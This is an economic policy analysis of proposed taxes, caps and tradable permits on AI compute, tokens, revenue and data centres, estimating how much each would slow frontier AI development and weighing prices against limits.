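Another difficulty is deciding what counts as R&D. A model that writes synthetic data is technically doing inference, though its output will train the next model. A developer's staff also use its models for ordinary work such as finance. Calero would count any compute or API spending that the company controls and whose outputs benefit R&D in some way. This definition covers synthetic data but leaves other cases unclear. An assistant that saves the finance department money may free that money for research, and Faivre and Cen note that logs of customers' conversations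 can become training data. At Anthropic, the uncertain categories are part of the largest item of compute spending.

Calero suggests checking a company's figures by subtracting its inference compute from its total, but a dishonest company could label research as inference. The cap on single runs would help because a huge training run is hard to disguise, though it would not affect thousands of small experiments.

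The unit of taxation also affects how much tax each activity bears. Calero would count operations, including those in failed runs, because spending and chip-hours are easier to manipulate. But Denain and Wu explain that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because researchers wait, debug and restart failed jobs. If a chip does half as many operations an hour in experiments as in a final run, experiments bear half as much tax per hour of rented time, even though they are the activity Calero most wants to slow.

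A company could also avoid the tax by splitting itself up. In the example, two companies with 95 units each would owe nothing, so the law would have to count related companies as one. Separate rivals are a harder problem, because the tax and cap would bind the leaders while followers could keep learning from published research, rumours and the leaders' own products. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to imitate it. Calero accepts that limits on individual companies might not be enough and that the whole field might need a limit.

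### The token tax of Irwin and colleagues

Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, charged as a percentage of the customer's token bill at the point of sale. The cloud company that runs the model would count the billed tokens and report the tax, subject to a series of audits. Developers with revenue below a set level would be exempt, and governments could delay the tax until AI was clearly transforming the economy.

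Irwin and colleagues want separate tax rates for families of models and an adjustment for language. Developers cut text into tokens in different ways, and the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others, so a single rate per token would tax some speakers more heavily for saying the same thing.

Brian Slesinsky had earlier suggested a small fixed tax on each request to a model, to discourage people from leaving AI systems running unsupervised in a loop. Mowshowitz replied that a fixed tax would push users to pack as much as possible into each request and to prefer the most powerful model, since only a valuable answer would be worth the tax. A percentage tax doesn't give users this reason to choose a more powerful model.

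The token tax is best suited to harms that grow with the volume of use, such as job loss and mass-produced false or misleading text. But it also raises the price of AI tools that help nurses or teachers without replacing anyone. And a firm that runs an open-weight model itself doesn't owe the tax. Irwin and colleagues consider this an unsolved problem and suggest monitoring at the chip level.

A tax on only final consumption would be hard to apply to subscriptions. It would exempt business customers and leave mostly individuals to pay, and Hindustan Times notes that individuals can buy Claude through a fixed monthly subscription. Subscribers have no token bill to tax. The government could take 10% of the subscription fee instead, but a subscriber would then pay the same tax for asking one question a month as for asking a thousand.

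### FLOP tax or token tax?

Irwin and colleagues compare their token tax with a tax on FLOPs. Both taxes rise with use, and the researchers rate both as easy to audit, although they concede elsewhere that FLOPs may be easier. They rate the risk to innovation as high for the FLOP tax and low for the token tax, but someone who wants to slow AI development would see that higher risk as a reason to prefer the FLOP tax.

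They argue mainly from an example. A model writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens, and the developer then improves the model so that it writes the same tokens with half as many operations. The website is worth as much as before and displaces as much human work, but the FLOP tax on it halves. They say the token tax would stay the same, which makes it a steadier measure of the work that AI replaces.

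The halving depends on a better model. If a better chip carries out the same operations at half the cost, the FLOP tax on the website stays the same and doubles as a share of the computing cost. A FLOP tax therefore becomes a heavier burden as chips improve and a lighter one as models improve.

The token tax in the example would not stay the same either, because it is a percentage of the price. At $40 per million tokens, 1,000 tokens cost 4 cents and a 10% tax adds 0.4 cents. If the developer passes on the saving and halves its price, the tax halves too. Developers do pass on savings. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said in September that Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and better efficiency. A percentage tax on the same task would also have fallen by about 40%. Only a fixed charge per token would stay the same, as the example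 requires, and that charge would be largest relative to price for the cheapest models.

For harms that come from what a model can do, however, a FLOP tax has an advantage over a token tax because it raises the cost of building the model. A token tax does not cover training or a company's own use of its models. Neither tax can target dangerous requests specifically.

Based on Anthropic's accounts, a 10% tax on everything it sold in the first half of 2026 would have come to about $1.6 billion. A 10% tax on its spending on compute for training, research and internal use would have come to roughly $600 million. Although smaller, the compute tax would have raised the price of each new experiment by 10%, while the sales tax would have left that price unchanged.

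A FLOP tax becomes less effective as training methods improve, because a developer that needs half the operations to reach the same capability pays half the tax on an equally dangerous model. Irwin and colleagues are open to combining it with a token tax. That would make sense if the token tax were used to address effects on jobs and raise revenue, the FLOP tax were used to manage the pace of development, and each rate were set separately.

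### Charging more for more capable models

Calero's second tax applies to use and is aimed only at job loss. Its rate rises with the capability of the model, on the assumption that weaker systems mostly help workers while stronger ones replace them. A flat token tax would charge both at the same rate. If the rate were 2% for ordinary models and 20% for the most capable, a firm that drafts letters with an ordinary model would pay little extra, while a firm that replaces its lawyers with a frontier model would pay much more.

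Calero treats the assumption as something to test. If job losses depend on how much AI is used, regardless of the model, the tax should have one flat rate. If AI use doesn't replace workers even when models are highly capable, governments shouldn't impose the tax. This is sensible, but the tax then can't start until statistics show which systems are replacing which workers, and the systems may change by then.

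There is also no good way to measure capability. Calero admits that the number of operations behind each answer is a poor measure, because a weak model can run for a long time and a strong one can use few operations. Test scores would be more direct, but taxing them would give developers a reason to do badly on the tests. However capability is measured, open-weight models limit the tax rate, because customers will run one themselves once the tax outweighs the trouble of doing so. Calero concludes that a tax is the wrong tool if open-weight models become good enough to replace workers.

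### Revenue and profit

Revenue shows who is gaining from AI, which makes it a reasonable base for a tax meant to share those gains. It is a poor measure of harm, since a dollar from a cancer researcher counts the same as a dollar from a spammer. A revenue tax might still slow development a little, because developers use revenue to fund research and attract investors.

Companies can also move revenue around. Epoch AI explains that when cloud companies resell a developer's models, the accounting differs between partnerships. Anthropic books the whole price of such sales as its own revenue. OpenAI used to book only 20% of what Microsoft earned from selling its models, and it has received no share since a new agreement in April 2026. On a $100 sale, a 3% tax on developers' revenue would collect $3 from Anthropic. It would have collected 60 cents from OpenAI under the old agreement, and it would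 now collect nothing unless Microsoft also owed the tax.

Profit is an even weaker base for taxing harms from powerful models. Faivre and Cen see some merit in taxing unusually high profits, because the money would come from the large firms that gain most from building such models, but they accept that the tax would not put a price on any particular danger. A firm building these models can also owe nothing. Anthropic would have owed no such tax for the first half of 2026, when its research spending left it with an operating loss of $693 million.

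### Matching the harm to the base

Faivre and Cen suggest taxing close to the customer when harm grows with use and customers can switch to something less harmful. When the harm comes from building or releasing a model and is irreversible, they would tax the developer's own activity. They would not tax some harms, such as discrimination and the loss of privacy, because taxing them would imply that a company may violate people's rights as long as it pays.

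The table applies this reasoning to the harms that advocates of AI taxes most often cite. "Strong" means shrinking the base would nearly always shrink the harm, "partial" means it often would, and "slight" means the two are barely related. No base has a strong link to catastrophic misuse or loss of control, because chips, operations, tokens and dollars are indirect measures of what a model can do.

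| Harm | Chips and data centres | Electricity | R&D compute | Single training runs | Tokens | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strain on the power grid | Partial | Strong | Partial | Slight | Partial | Slight |
| Job loss | Slight | Slight | Partial | Slight | Partial | Slight |
| AI advancing faster than society can adapt | Partial | Slight | Strong | Partial | Slight | Slight |
| Catastrophic misuse or loss of control | Slight | Slight | Partial | Partial | Slight | Slight |

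## How much would a tax slow frontier AI development?

A compute tax slows development only if it leads developers to buy less compute. Because their purchases are growing very fast, the effect is easiest to understand as a delay, meaning how much later developers reach a given amount of compute than they otherwise would. The delay depends on the tax rate, how strongly buyers respond to price, and how fast their purchases would grow without the tax.

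### From a price rise to a delay

The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought falls when the price rises by 1%. Doubling the price halves the quantity if the elasticity is 1, but cuts it by only about 19% if the elasticity is 0.3. If a tax raises the price by a fraction *t* and the elasticity is *e*, buyers purchase 1/(1 + *t*)<sup>*e*</sup> of what they would otherwise have bought.

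Suppose that purchases multiply by *G* every year, with or without the tax. The taxed buyers catch up with the amount they would have bought after *d* years, when growth has made up for the cut, so *G*<sup>*d*</sup> = (1 + *t*)<sup>*e*</sup>. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

delay in years = *e* × ln(1 + *t*) / ln(*G*)

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a 100% tax causes a delay of 0.693/0.916 years, or about nine months, if the elasticity is 1, and under three months if it is 0.3. The table gives other combinations at the same growth rate.

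| Tax as a share of price | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 days | 19 days | 39 days |
| 10% | 11 days | 38 days | 76 days |
| 50% | 1.6 months | 5.3 months | 10.6 months |
| 100% | 2.7 months | 9.1 months | 18.2 months |
| 300% | 5.4 months | 18.2 months | 36.3 months |

The formula assumes that the buyer's price rises by the full amount of the tax. When chips are scarce, sellers may have to absorb some of the tax, which shortens the delay.

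The growth rate could also change. Epoch AI put it at roughly 6-fold in 2023 and sees signs that it has slowed further since 2024, though these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If growth slowed to 2-fold a year, a 100% tax at an elasticity of 1 would cause a one-year delay.

Chip sales are only a proxy for the compute that frontier developers use for research and training. Most chips go elsewhere, and each developer divides its compute between research and customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4-fold a year up to the end of 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. A given tax delays a faster-growing developer less, so at 4-fold growth the nine-month delay shrinks to six months.

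A tax on new chips also takes time to work, because developers keep the chips they already have. If the tax halves purchases and no chips wear out, then after one year the total stock is about five months behind where it would have been without the tax, and after two years it is about seven months behind.

### Why a constant tax doesn't change the growth rate

A constant percentage tax delays the growth of compute but doesn't change its rate. If the tax halves what developers buy this year, they still buy 2.5 times that amount next year, so they are nine months behind where they would have been without the tax in both 2027 and 2035.

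Slowing the growth itself requires a tax that keeps rising. To cut growth from 2.5-fold to 2-fold a year, purchases must fall a further 20% each year relative to the untaxed path. At an elasticity of 1, the price including tax must rise 25% a year relative to the untaxed price. A tax that starts at zero would reach 25% after one year, 95% after three and 205% after five, when developers would be buying about a third as much as they would without the tax. At an elasticity of 0.3, the price including tax would have to more than double every year relative to the untaxed price.

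Even with the rising tax at an elasticity of 1, the price buyers pay for compute would fall by about 16% a year, because compute keeps getting cheaper. Epoch AI reports that performance per dollar spent on AI chips has grown by an average of 49% a year, so the price of a unit of computing power has fallen by about a third a year.

A fixed tax per unit of computing power would rise relative to the price as chips got cheaper, without the government having to vote for an increase every year. A tax equal to 10% of today's price would be about 73% of the price in five years if chips kept improving at the same rate. Industry would anticipate this and press legislators to cut the tax.

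### What the studies of demand found

Most of the evidence on how price affects demand for AI models comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to many companies' models through one API. Estimates of how much a 1% price increase reduces use range from almost zero to nearly 2%.

The lowest estimate of price elasticity comes from *State of AI* (Aubakirova and colleagues, 2026), a study by staff of OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z. It plotted each model's price against its use and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. But the study compared different models without adjusting for quality. Better models cost more and also attract more use, so this method hides much of the effect of price.

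Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, avoided the problem by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model at different prices. Their preliminary short-run elasticities are just above 1. When they did not account for differences in quality between models, the estimate fell by about half. Some of the response may come from OpenRouter's software rather than from customers, since the software often chooses the host and takes price into account.

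*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student thesis by Lisk (2026), covers the 27 weeks up to February 2026. The prices of individual models barely changed in that time, so Lisk grouped the models by maker and by tier, such as flagship or value, and used the number and quality of competing models to separate the effect of price from that of demand. Lisk estimated an average elasticity of 0.78, assuming that the recorded use was half of the whole market, and 1.10 assuming that it was two thirds. Customers switched far more readily among open-weight models, or among closed ones, than between the two groups.

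The highest elasticity estimates come from a price cut. OpenAI discounted two of its GPT-5.6 models on OpenRouter from 27 July to 14 August 2026, by 60% for the mid-range Terra and 90% for the cheap Luna during most of that time. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, implying elasticities of about 1.9 and 1.1. These estimates are almost certainly too high. The models had launched on 9 July, so their use was probably growing anyway. When the discounts ended and prices doubled, average use of the two models rose to 1.38 times its level during the discounts.

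About three quarters of the market share that Terra and Luna gained came from other companies. All the studies that measure demand for one product among many include this kind of switching, because a customer facing a higher price can go to a competitor. A tax on every model removes that option, so total use would fall by less than these estimates suggest. On the other hand, the studies all cover short periods, and a company deciding whether to build its business around AI may take years to respond to price.

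None of this measures demand for R&D compute. The most useful evidence on rented chips comes from Epoch AI, which found that the price of an hour of chip time rose about 30% from the start of 2026 to May. It thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. Anthropic was on course to double its quarterly compute spending to about $6 billion, and agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for data-centre capacity from xAI, possibly at a large premium. Demand was rising at the same time, so these figures can't be used to estimate an elasticity, but they do show that a 30% price rise was not enough to stop the leading developers from expanding.

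Demand for data-centre electricity should respond to its own price even less than demand for compute does. A chip needs a certain amount of power to do a certain amount of work, so in the short run operators can save electricity only by computing less. If electricity makes up a tenth of the cost of compute, a 10% rise in its price makes compute 1% more expensive. If demand for compute has an elasticity of 1, operators then use 1% less compute and so 1% less electricity, which means the elasticity of demand for electricity is only 0.1. Over several years it would be higher, because operators could buy more efficient chips.

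### Racing and money

In the standard economic model of a contest, developers racing to be first still buy less compute when a tax raises its price. Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth $100 billion, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the compute they buy between them. In equilibrium, each spends $25 billion, whatever the price of compute. If a tax doubles the price, each still spends $25 billion but gets half as much compute, which is an elasticity of exactly 1. Their chances of winning stay the same because both pay the tax.

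An elasticity below 1 means that developers spend more in total when the price goes up. They might do so if the prize goes to whoever first reaches a certain capability and there is no cheap way to reach it. A developer that needs a training run of a particular size to match a competitor will try to find the money. It might also take chips away from serving customers, at least for a few months, to keep its research going.

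How much a tax would slow development depends partly on whether developers can raise the extra money to pay it. So far they have been able to raise more. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times what it spent in 2025, and Epoch AI expected global investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year. A developer with this much access to capital could pay a tax of a few per cent without cutting its research.

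There are signs that funding is limited, though. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, draw on savings or sell shares to keep building at the same pace. A developer that has raised all the money it can has an elasticity of at least 1, because a fixed budget buys proportionately less compute when the price rises. If the higher price also makes investors doubt the returns, the budget shrinks and the elasticity exceeds 1.

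An elasticity between 0.3 and 1 seems a reasonable guess for the leading developers while capital remains plentiful, but it could rise well above 1 in a downturn. A tax would therefore have little effect during a boom, when people worried about the pace of AI most want it to work, and the largest effect when investment was already falling.

### Getting more out of each chip

A developer can also respond to a tax by using its compute more efficiently. Developers have strong reasons to do this anyway, and the gains can be much larger than the taxes under discussion. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that three weeks after launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI cut the price of Luna by roughly 80%, to 20 cents per million input tokens, after making the systems that serve it more efficient. Competition from cheap Chinese models had also put pressure on its prices. A token tax of about 400%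 would be needed to return Luna to its earlier price. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* adds that more capable models help its staff find the next improvements.

The same thing happens in training. Suppose that better methods triple what each unit of compute can do every year. Combined with the 2.5-fold annual growth in compute itself, a developer's effective compute then grows 7.5-fold a year. If methods improve at that speed regardless of the tax, because the ideas come from published research or from clever staff, the nine-month delay in compute delays a given capability by only about four months.

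But if Calero is right that most improvements in method come from experiments, a developer that gets its compute nine months late also gets its better methods nine months late, so its capabilities are delayed by the full nine months. Calero adds that some discoveries are only possible at scale. For example, Calero notes that the reasoning techniques behind recent models wouldn't have worked on a model as small as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The delay is probably between four and nine months, and closer to nine if the tax covers experiments as well as final runs.

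A narrower tax would leave developers more ways around it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes how leading companies reportedly got disappointing results from ever larger pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. They then turned to "reasoning" systems, which spend more compute on working through each answer. A tax on large training runs would similarly push them towards methods that the tax doesn't cover. Some customers could also avoid a tax on API use by moving to open-weight models.

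### Does progress rebound when the tax ends?

Calero warns that restraint can create an overhang, a gap between what developers are doing and what they could do if the restraint ended. Suppose a government stops training runs above a certain size for six months. Chips and methods keep improving during the pause, so when it ends, the same money pays for a much bigger jump than before. Progress is then faster than it would have been without the pause, which makes up much of the lost time.

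The same can happen with a tax. Suppose a 100% tax on new chips lasts two years, the elasticity is 1, and purchases return to their untaxed path as soon as the tax ends. If no chips wear out and today's stock of compute is 1, the stock changes as follows.

| End of year | Stock without the tax | Stock with a two-year tax | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 30% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 42% |
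| 3 | 15.6 | 13.0 | 17% |
| 4 | 39.1 | 36.4 | 7% |

In the third year the stock grows 3.6-fold instead of 2.5-fold. Two years after the tax ends, almost none of its effect remains. A pause in training could produce a sharper rebound, because chips would pile up during the pause and be ready when it ended. A tax on chips prevents some of them from being made, and the factories need time to catch up.

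Calero worries that the rebound might come during a "critical window" when models are close to a dangerous capability but haven't reached it, which is when Calero thinks safety researchers can do the most useful work. A restraint that ends before the window opens doesn't lengthen it, and a rebound during the window makes it shorter than if nobody had intervened. The restraint also becomes harder to enforce as the overhang grows, because more companies and countries can afford to break it and they gain more by doing so.

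Calero thinks taxes work better here than fixed caps because developers will pay more for compute as AI becomes more valuable. They keep buying more despite the tax, which relieves some of the pressure from rising demand. The drawback is that the tax slows development less over time.

The overhang argument has several replies, some of which Calero raises in notes to the same essay. In a long slowdown, weaker demand for compute would also hold back chipmakers, who improve their products partly through experience and large-scale production, so the overhang would grow more slowly each year. Compute is also already scarce, so demand might exceed supply even under a restraint, giving chipmakers little reason to slow down or leave capacity idle. Progress may also reach physical limits before the restraint ends, in which case there would be nothing to rebound to.

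The critical-window argument also depends on what the extra time is for. It is strong if the time is for testing dangerous models, which nobody can do until similar models exist. It is weaker if the time is for training inspectors, passing laws or helping workers change jobs, since that work is useful even if it comes early. Still, a short tax followed by an abrupt repeal is hard to defend in either case. If a government wants a lasting delay, it has to keep the tax or lower it gradually.

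### The rates now on the table

New taxes on data centres are more likely than they were in the summer. Democrats will have majorities in both houses of Congress from January, and Wyden, who is due to chair the Senate Finance Committee, has turned his staff's proposal into draft legislation. Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) notes that the draft doesn't specify the tax rate, but that the rate would be higher for data centres that the largest cloud companies use. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wants to tax data centres' gross revenue at 10% and end the first-year deduction for equipment.

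If operators pass on the whole cost, Gallego's plan would make compute about 13% more expensive. That would delay developers by about seven weeks at an elasticity of 1 and two weeks at 0.3. Wyden's original package would make compute about 5% more expensive and delay them by between 6 and 19 days. Salinas's charge on electricity would add less than 1% to the price of renting a chip and delay them by four days at most.

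The Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* makes Wyden's tax sound much heavier, arguing that even a low single-digit rate could push total taxes on data centres above 100% of their profits in some parts of the country. Both descriptions can be right. If an operator earns $5 of profit on $100 of revenue, a 3% tax on receipts takes 60% of that profit. The operator can't absorb that for long, so it charges more, builds somewhere else or doesn't build. But the developer renting the chips needs to pay only about 3% more to restore the operator's profit.

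A tax on tokens or revenue can slow research only by reducing the money available for it. A 3% tax on Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026 would have come to about $480 million. If Anthropic could neither raise its prices nor borrow, and cut its spending on compute for research, training and internal use by the full amount, it would have had about 8% less of that compute, a delay of roughly a month. In practice, it could raise prices somewhat and borrow some of the money.

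Only Cuban's fixed charge per token could change customers' behaviour noticeably, and only for cheap models. A request to Luna with 10,000 tokens in and 2,000 out costs 0.44 cents, and the charge would add as much as 0.6 cents, so customers would have good reason to use Luna less.

None of these taxes would plausibly change whether a leading developer trains its next model or how large the run is. They might affect where a company builds a data centre, or whether a small developer with little cash runs a few more experiments. This conclusion doesn't depend much on the elasticity. For a 5% tax to delay development by nine months, the elasticity would have to be about 14, several times any of the estimates above. When GPT-4 was new, Mowshowitz similarly wrote that a tax on API calls would at best gain "a small amount of time" unless it made up most of the cost of use.

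A high enough tax could substantially delay frontier AI development. At today's growth rate, delaying compute purchases by one year would take a tax of 150% if the price elasticity of demand is 1, and roughly 2,000% if it is 0.3.

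## Should governments set a price or a limit?

A government that wants developers to use less compute can tax each unit or set a legal maximum. If officials knew what every unit was worth to a developer, the choice would hardly matter, because they could calculate the tax that produced any quantity they wanted. But developers know far more than officials do about the value of their projects. If officials set a tax, they don't know in advance how much compute developers will buy, and if they set a limit, they may never learn how much it cost developers.

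### Weitzman's comparison

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman showed that which of these mistakes does more damage depends on two slopes. Marginal benefit is what one more unit of compute is worth to a firm, minus what the firm pays the supplier for it. It falls by *c* with each unit because the firm does its best projects first. Marginal harm is the damage one more unit does to everyone else, and it rises by *b* with each unit.

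Suppose officials think 10 units is the ideal quantity, because marginal benefit and marginal harm are both 20 at that point. They can limit the firm to 10 units or tax it 20 per unit. The firm knows its true marginal benefit, which is equally likely to be 2 higher or 2 lower than officials think.

Suppose *c* = 1 and *b* = 3, so that harm rises steeply. If compute is worth 2 more per unit than officials think, the taxed firm buys 12 units instead of 10, because its marginal benefit falls from 22 to 20 over those two extra units. They are worth 42 to the firm and cause 46 of harm. If compute is worth 2 less per unit, the firm stops at 8 units, giving up 38 of benefit to spare other people 34 of harm. In both cases, society is 4 worse off than under the limit.

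If *b* is instead 0.25, each extra unit does only slightly more harm than the last. The two extra units do only 40.5 of harm, and the two units that the less keen firm gives up would have done 39.5. The tax beats the limit by 1.5 in both cases, because the firm adjusts to what it knows and the harm per unit hardly changes.

For the general rule, let *x* be the number of units above or below 10, and let *θ* be the gap between the firm's true marginal benefit and the officials' estimate. Moving by *x* units changes society's total gain by *θx* − (*b* + *c*)*x*²/2. A limit keeps *x* at zero. A taxed firm moves until its marginal benefit equals the tax again, so *x* = *θ*/*c* and the gain is *θ*²(*c* − *b*)/(2*c*²). On average *θ*² is the variance *s*², a measure of how much the firm knows that officials don't. This gives:

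advantage of a price over a limit = *s*²(*c* − *b*)/(2*c*²)

The variance in the example is 4, so the formula gives −4 when *b* is 3 and 1.5 when *b* is 0.25. A price is better when marginal benefit is steeper than marginal harm, and a limit is better when marginal harm is steeper.

When harm is steep, a price does even worse if the firm's marginal benefit curve is flatter. With *b* at 3 and *c* at 0.5, the limit's advantage is 20, because under a price a firm that values compute 2 more than expected buys four extra units instead of two. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) give the same reason for preferring limits when the firm's curve is flat: small errors in the price lead to large errors in quantity.

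If leading developers barely respond to price, their marginal benefit curve is steep, which favours a tax. But Weitzman's formula requires officials to know the slopes of both marginal benefit and marginal harm, and estimates of elasticity vary too widely for that. A government that wanted to halve purchases and assumed an elasticity of 1 would set a 100% tax. If the true elasticity were 0.3, it would need a tax of about 900%.

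Officials may also misjudge the general level of harm. If this error is unrelated to the firm's private information, the resulting loss is the same under a price or a limit, because the firm ignores the harm under both. With frontier AI, the error and the private information are probably related. A developer that finds its new methods work better than expected has more reason to buy compute, and the models it builds may also be more dangerous. Suppose that whenever compute is worth 1 more than officials expected, each unit also does *r* more harm. The advantage of a price then shrinks by *rs*²/*c*. In the example with *b* at 0.25, an *r* of only 0.375 eliminates the tax's advantage.

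Calero argues that taxes are normally attractive because they let the most valuable uses continue, but that this is no advantage if the highest bidders also create the most risk. Calero's example is a company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research.

### Sudden danger and gradual strain

Calero recommends taxes for harms that grow smoothly, such as unemployment and other social strain, and limits for catastrophic misuse or loss of control, where harm may rise suddenly. This fits Weitzman's result. If AI displaces 100,000 workers in a year, the last thousand cases are probably about as damaging as the thousand before them, so marginal harm is fairly flat. It would rise more steeply if retraining programmes filled up or a whole region lost its main employer.

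The case for a limit is strongest when officials know roughly where the danger starts. Officials who want to prevent training runs above 10<sup>27</sup> operations can forbid them, while a tax might be too low to stop a determined developer.

Uncertainty about the threshold weakens this argument. For example, a catastrophe might cause harm of 1,000 and happen once a developer passes a threshold that is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 100 units. Each extra unit has a 1% chance of causing the catastrophe, so it adds 10 in expected harm. Marginal harm is flat, so Weitzman's formula favours a price. If researchers could narrow the threshold to between 40 and 45 units, the first 40 units would add no expected harm and each of the next five would add 200, so a limit of 40 would clearly be better.

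The case for a limit on catastrophic risk depends partly on how well safety tests can locate the danger. Even if each additional unit of activity adds the same expected harm, that harm can be very large. If each unit is worth less than the harm it is expected to cause, the correct tax stops all the activity, just as a ban would.

Limits have another advantage when a single mistake is irreversible. If a carbon tax is too low for a year, some extra emissions occur, and the government can raise the tax the next year. If a tax on training is too low and a developer crosses a dangerous threshold, raising the tax afterwards may not help. However, Calero warns that a limit set too tightly could devastate the industry, whereas a tax gives companies more certainty about their costs.

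A fixed limit also gets stricter as demand grows. If purchases would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, a limit 20% above this year's level starts to restrict them after about ten weeks. After a year, it holds them to about half of what they would have been. Calero would therefore let limits rise at a rate that the government can adjust.

### A tax below a ceiling

A government can also use a tax for everyday decisions and a limit to rule out the worst outcome. Calero's plan for R&D compute does this, with a tax that rises as a company approaches a hard cap.

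Suppose marginal harm in the earlier example is a constant 20 up to 11 units, and any higher quantity causes a catastrophe. Marginal benefit still falls by 1 per unit, and the firm still knows whether compute is worth 2 more or 2 less than officials expect. The table shows how many units the firm buys and society's gain or loss compared with a limit of 10.

| Policy | Compute worth less than expected | Compute worth more than expected |
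|---|---|---|
| Limit of 10 | 10 units, 0 | 10 units, 0 |
| Limit of 11 | 11 units, −2.5 | 11 units, +1.5 |
| Tax of 20 | 8 units, +2 | 12 units, catastrophe |
| Tax of 20 and limit of 11 | 8 units, +2 | 11 units, +1.5 |

The tax gives the firm a reason to hold back when its projects aren't worth much, and the limit stops it when they are worth a great deal, so restraining the firm in both cases requires both tools.

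Combining a tax with a ceiling works only if companies sometimes choose to stay below the ceiling. If every leading developer is held back by its ceiling, the tax would raise money without changing how much compute any of them buys.

### Tradable permits

Tradable permits (cap-and-trade) fix the total quantity and let developers buy and sell shares of it. Suppose the government issues 200 permits, each good for one unit of compute, and splits them between two developers. If one values its last unit at $30 and the other at $10, both gain when the second sells the first a permit for $20, and total use stays at 200. Weitzman's comparison of prices and limits still applies to the total, which would not change even if compute turned out to be more valuable than officials expected.

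In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes permits for large training runs. The precedent is the European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005. Regulators issued too many permits at first, and the price crashed. They later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47%.

In Christoph's plan, a regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, cap their total compute and require permits for them. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier. A developer with strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8 would need 80 permits for a run of 100 units, while one with a multiplier of 1.5 would need 150. At $1 million per permit, the stronger safeguards would save $70 million on that run. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the rules.

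The multipliers give developers a financial reason to invest in safety, which a tax on compute alone doesn't. But with multipliers, the cap no longer fixes total compute. If every developer earned a multiplier of 0.8, then 1,000 permits would allow 1,250 units. The plan limits estimated risk, so it works only as well as the evaluators judge risk. Christoph accepts that "compute is not harm" and that developers might split up runs to stay below the threshold, but still thinks imperfect pricing is better than none.

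The most detailed proposal for AI permits in 2026, Bornstein and Bedi's *AI Cap-and-Trade*, aims to cut emissions and help academics and small companies compete by rewarding efficient computing. Bornstein and Bedi would require permits only for inference because they fear that limiting compute for development would harm research, so a developer could train a model of any size without a permit.

Companies above a set size would receive free permits each year, which they could use, sell or save. A company's allocation would be its computing output in FLOPs, multiplied by a benchmark for the power needed per FLOP and by an adjustment factor. The government could use this factor to reward clean energy or penalise past violations. A company that uses less power per FLOP than the benchmark would have permits left to sell, and an inefficient one would have to buy more.

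Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies use fewer FLOPs under their permit system, assuming that each company weighs the better performance it gets from more computation against the cost. If the error in a model's answers is inversely proportional to the FLOPs used, and the permit price doubles the cost of a FLOP, the company cuts its use by 29%. A tax equal to the permit price would produce the same cut. In their equations, the number of free permits affects only the company's profit or loss.

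However, the proof treats each company's allocation as fixed, whereas the proposed rule ties it to how much the company computes. If a company at the benchmark doubles its inference, it gets twice as many permits once its allocation is updated, which covers the extra use. A company that needs 10% more power than the benchmark has to buy permits for only the extra 10%. The rule rewards efficiency, as Bornstein and Bedi intend, but it would do little to limit total AI use.

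Calero's objection to cap-and-trade for AI is more basic. A tonne of carbon does the same damage wherever a factory emits it, so trading permits between factories doesn't change the total harm. But a FLOP in frontier research doesn't do the same harm as one in a start-up, so if a start-up sold its permits to a frontier developer, the danger could rise while total compute stayed the same. Frontier developers would often be the buyers because they can usually pay more. Christoph's multipliers and restriction to large runs would reduce this problem if evaluators could measure risk well.

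### Setting a tax when the harm is unknown

All these examples start from a known figure for harm, but there is no such figure for catastrophic risk from AI. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites a forecasting study in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates of extreme AI risk differed by a factor of about 100. A tax equal to expected harm would vary just as widely depending on whose estimate the government used.

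Even when people agree on the risk, the right tax can depend heavily on other assumptions. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each industry can switch to a faster-growing technology that might prove disastrous. In their main example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster will happen, and if it does, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the industries that have adopted the technology by then can't switch back. The damage in an affected industry is one to five times the value of what it produces with the technology.

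One study finds that society should adopt the technology slowly, taking about 40 years to use it everywhere if it grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Waiting is useful because each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one. In the study's example, that chance falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster.

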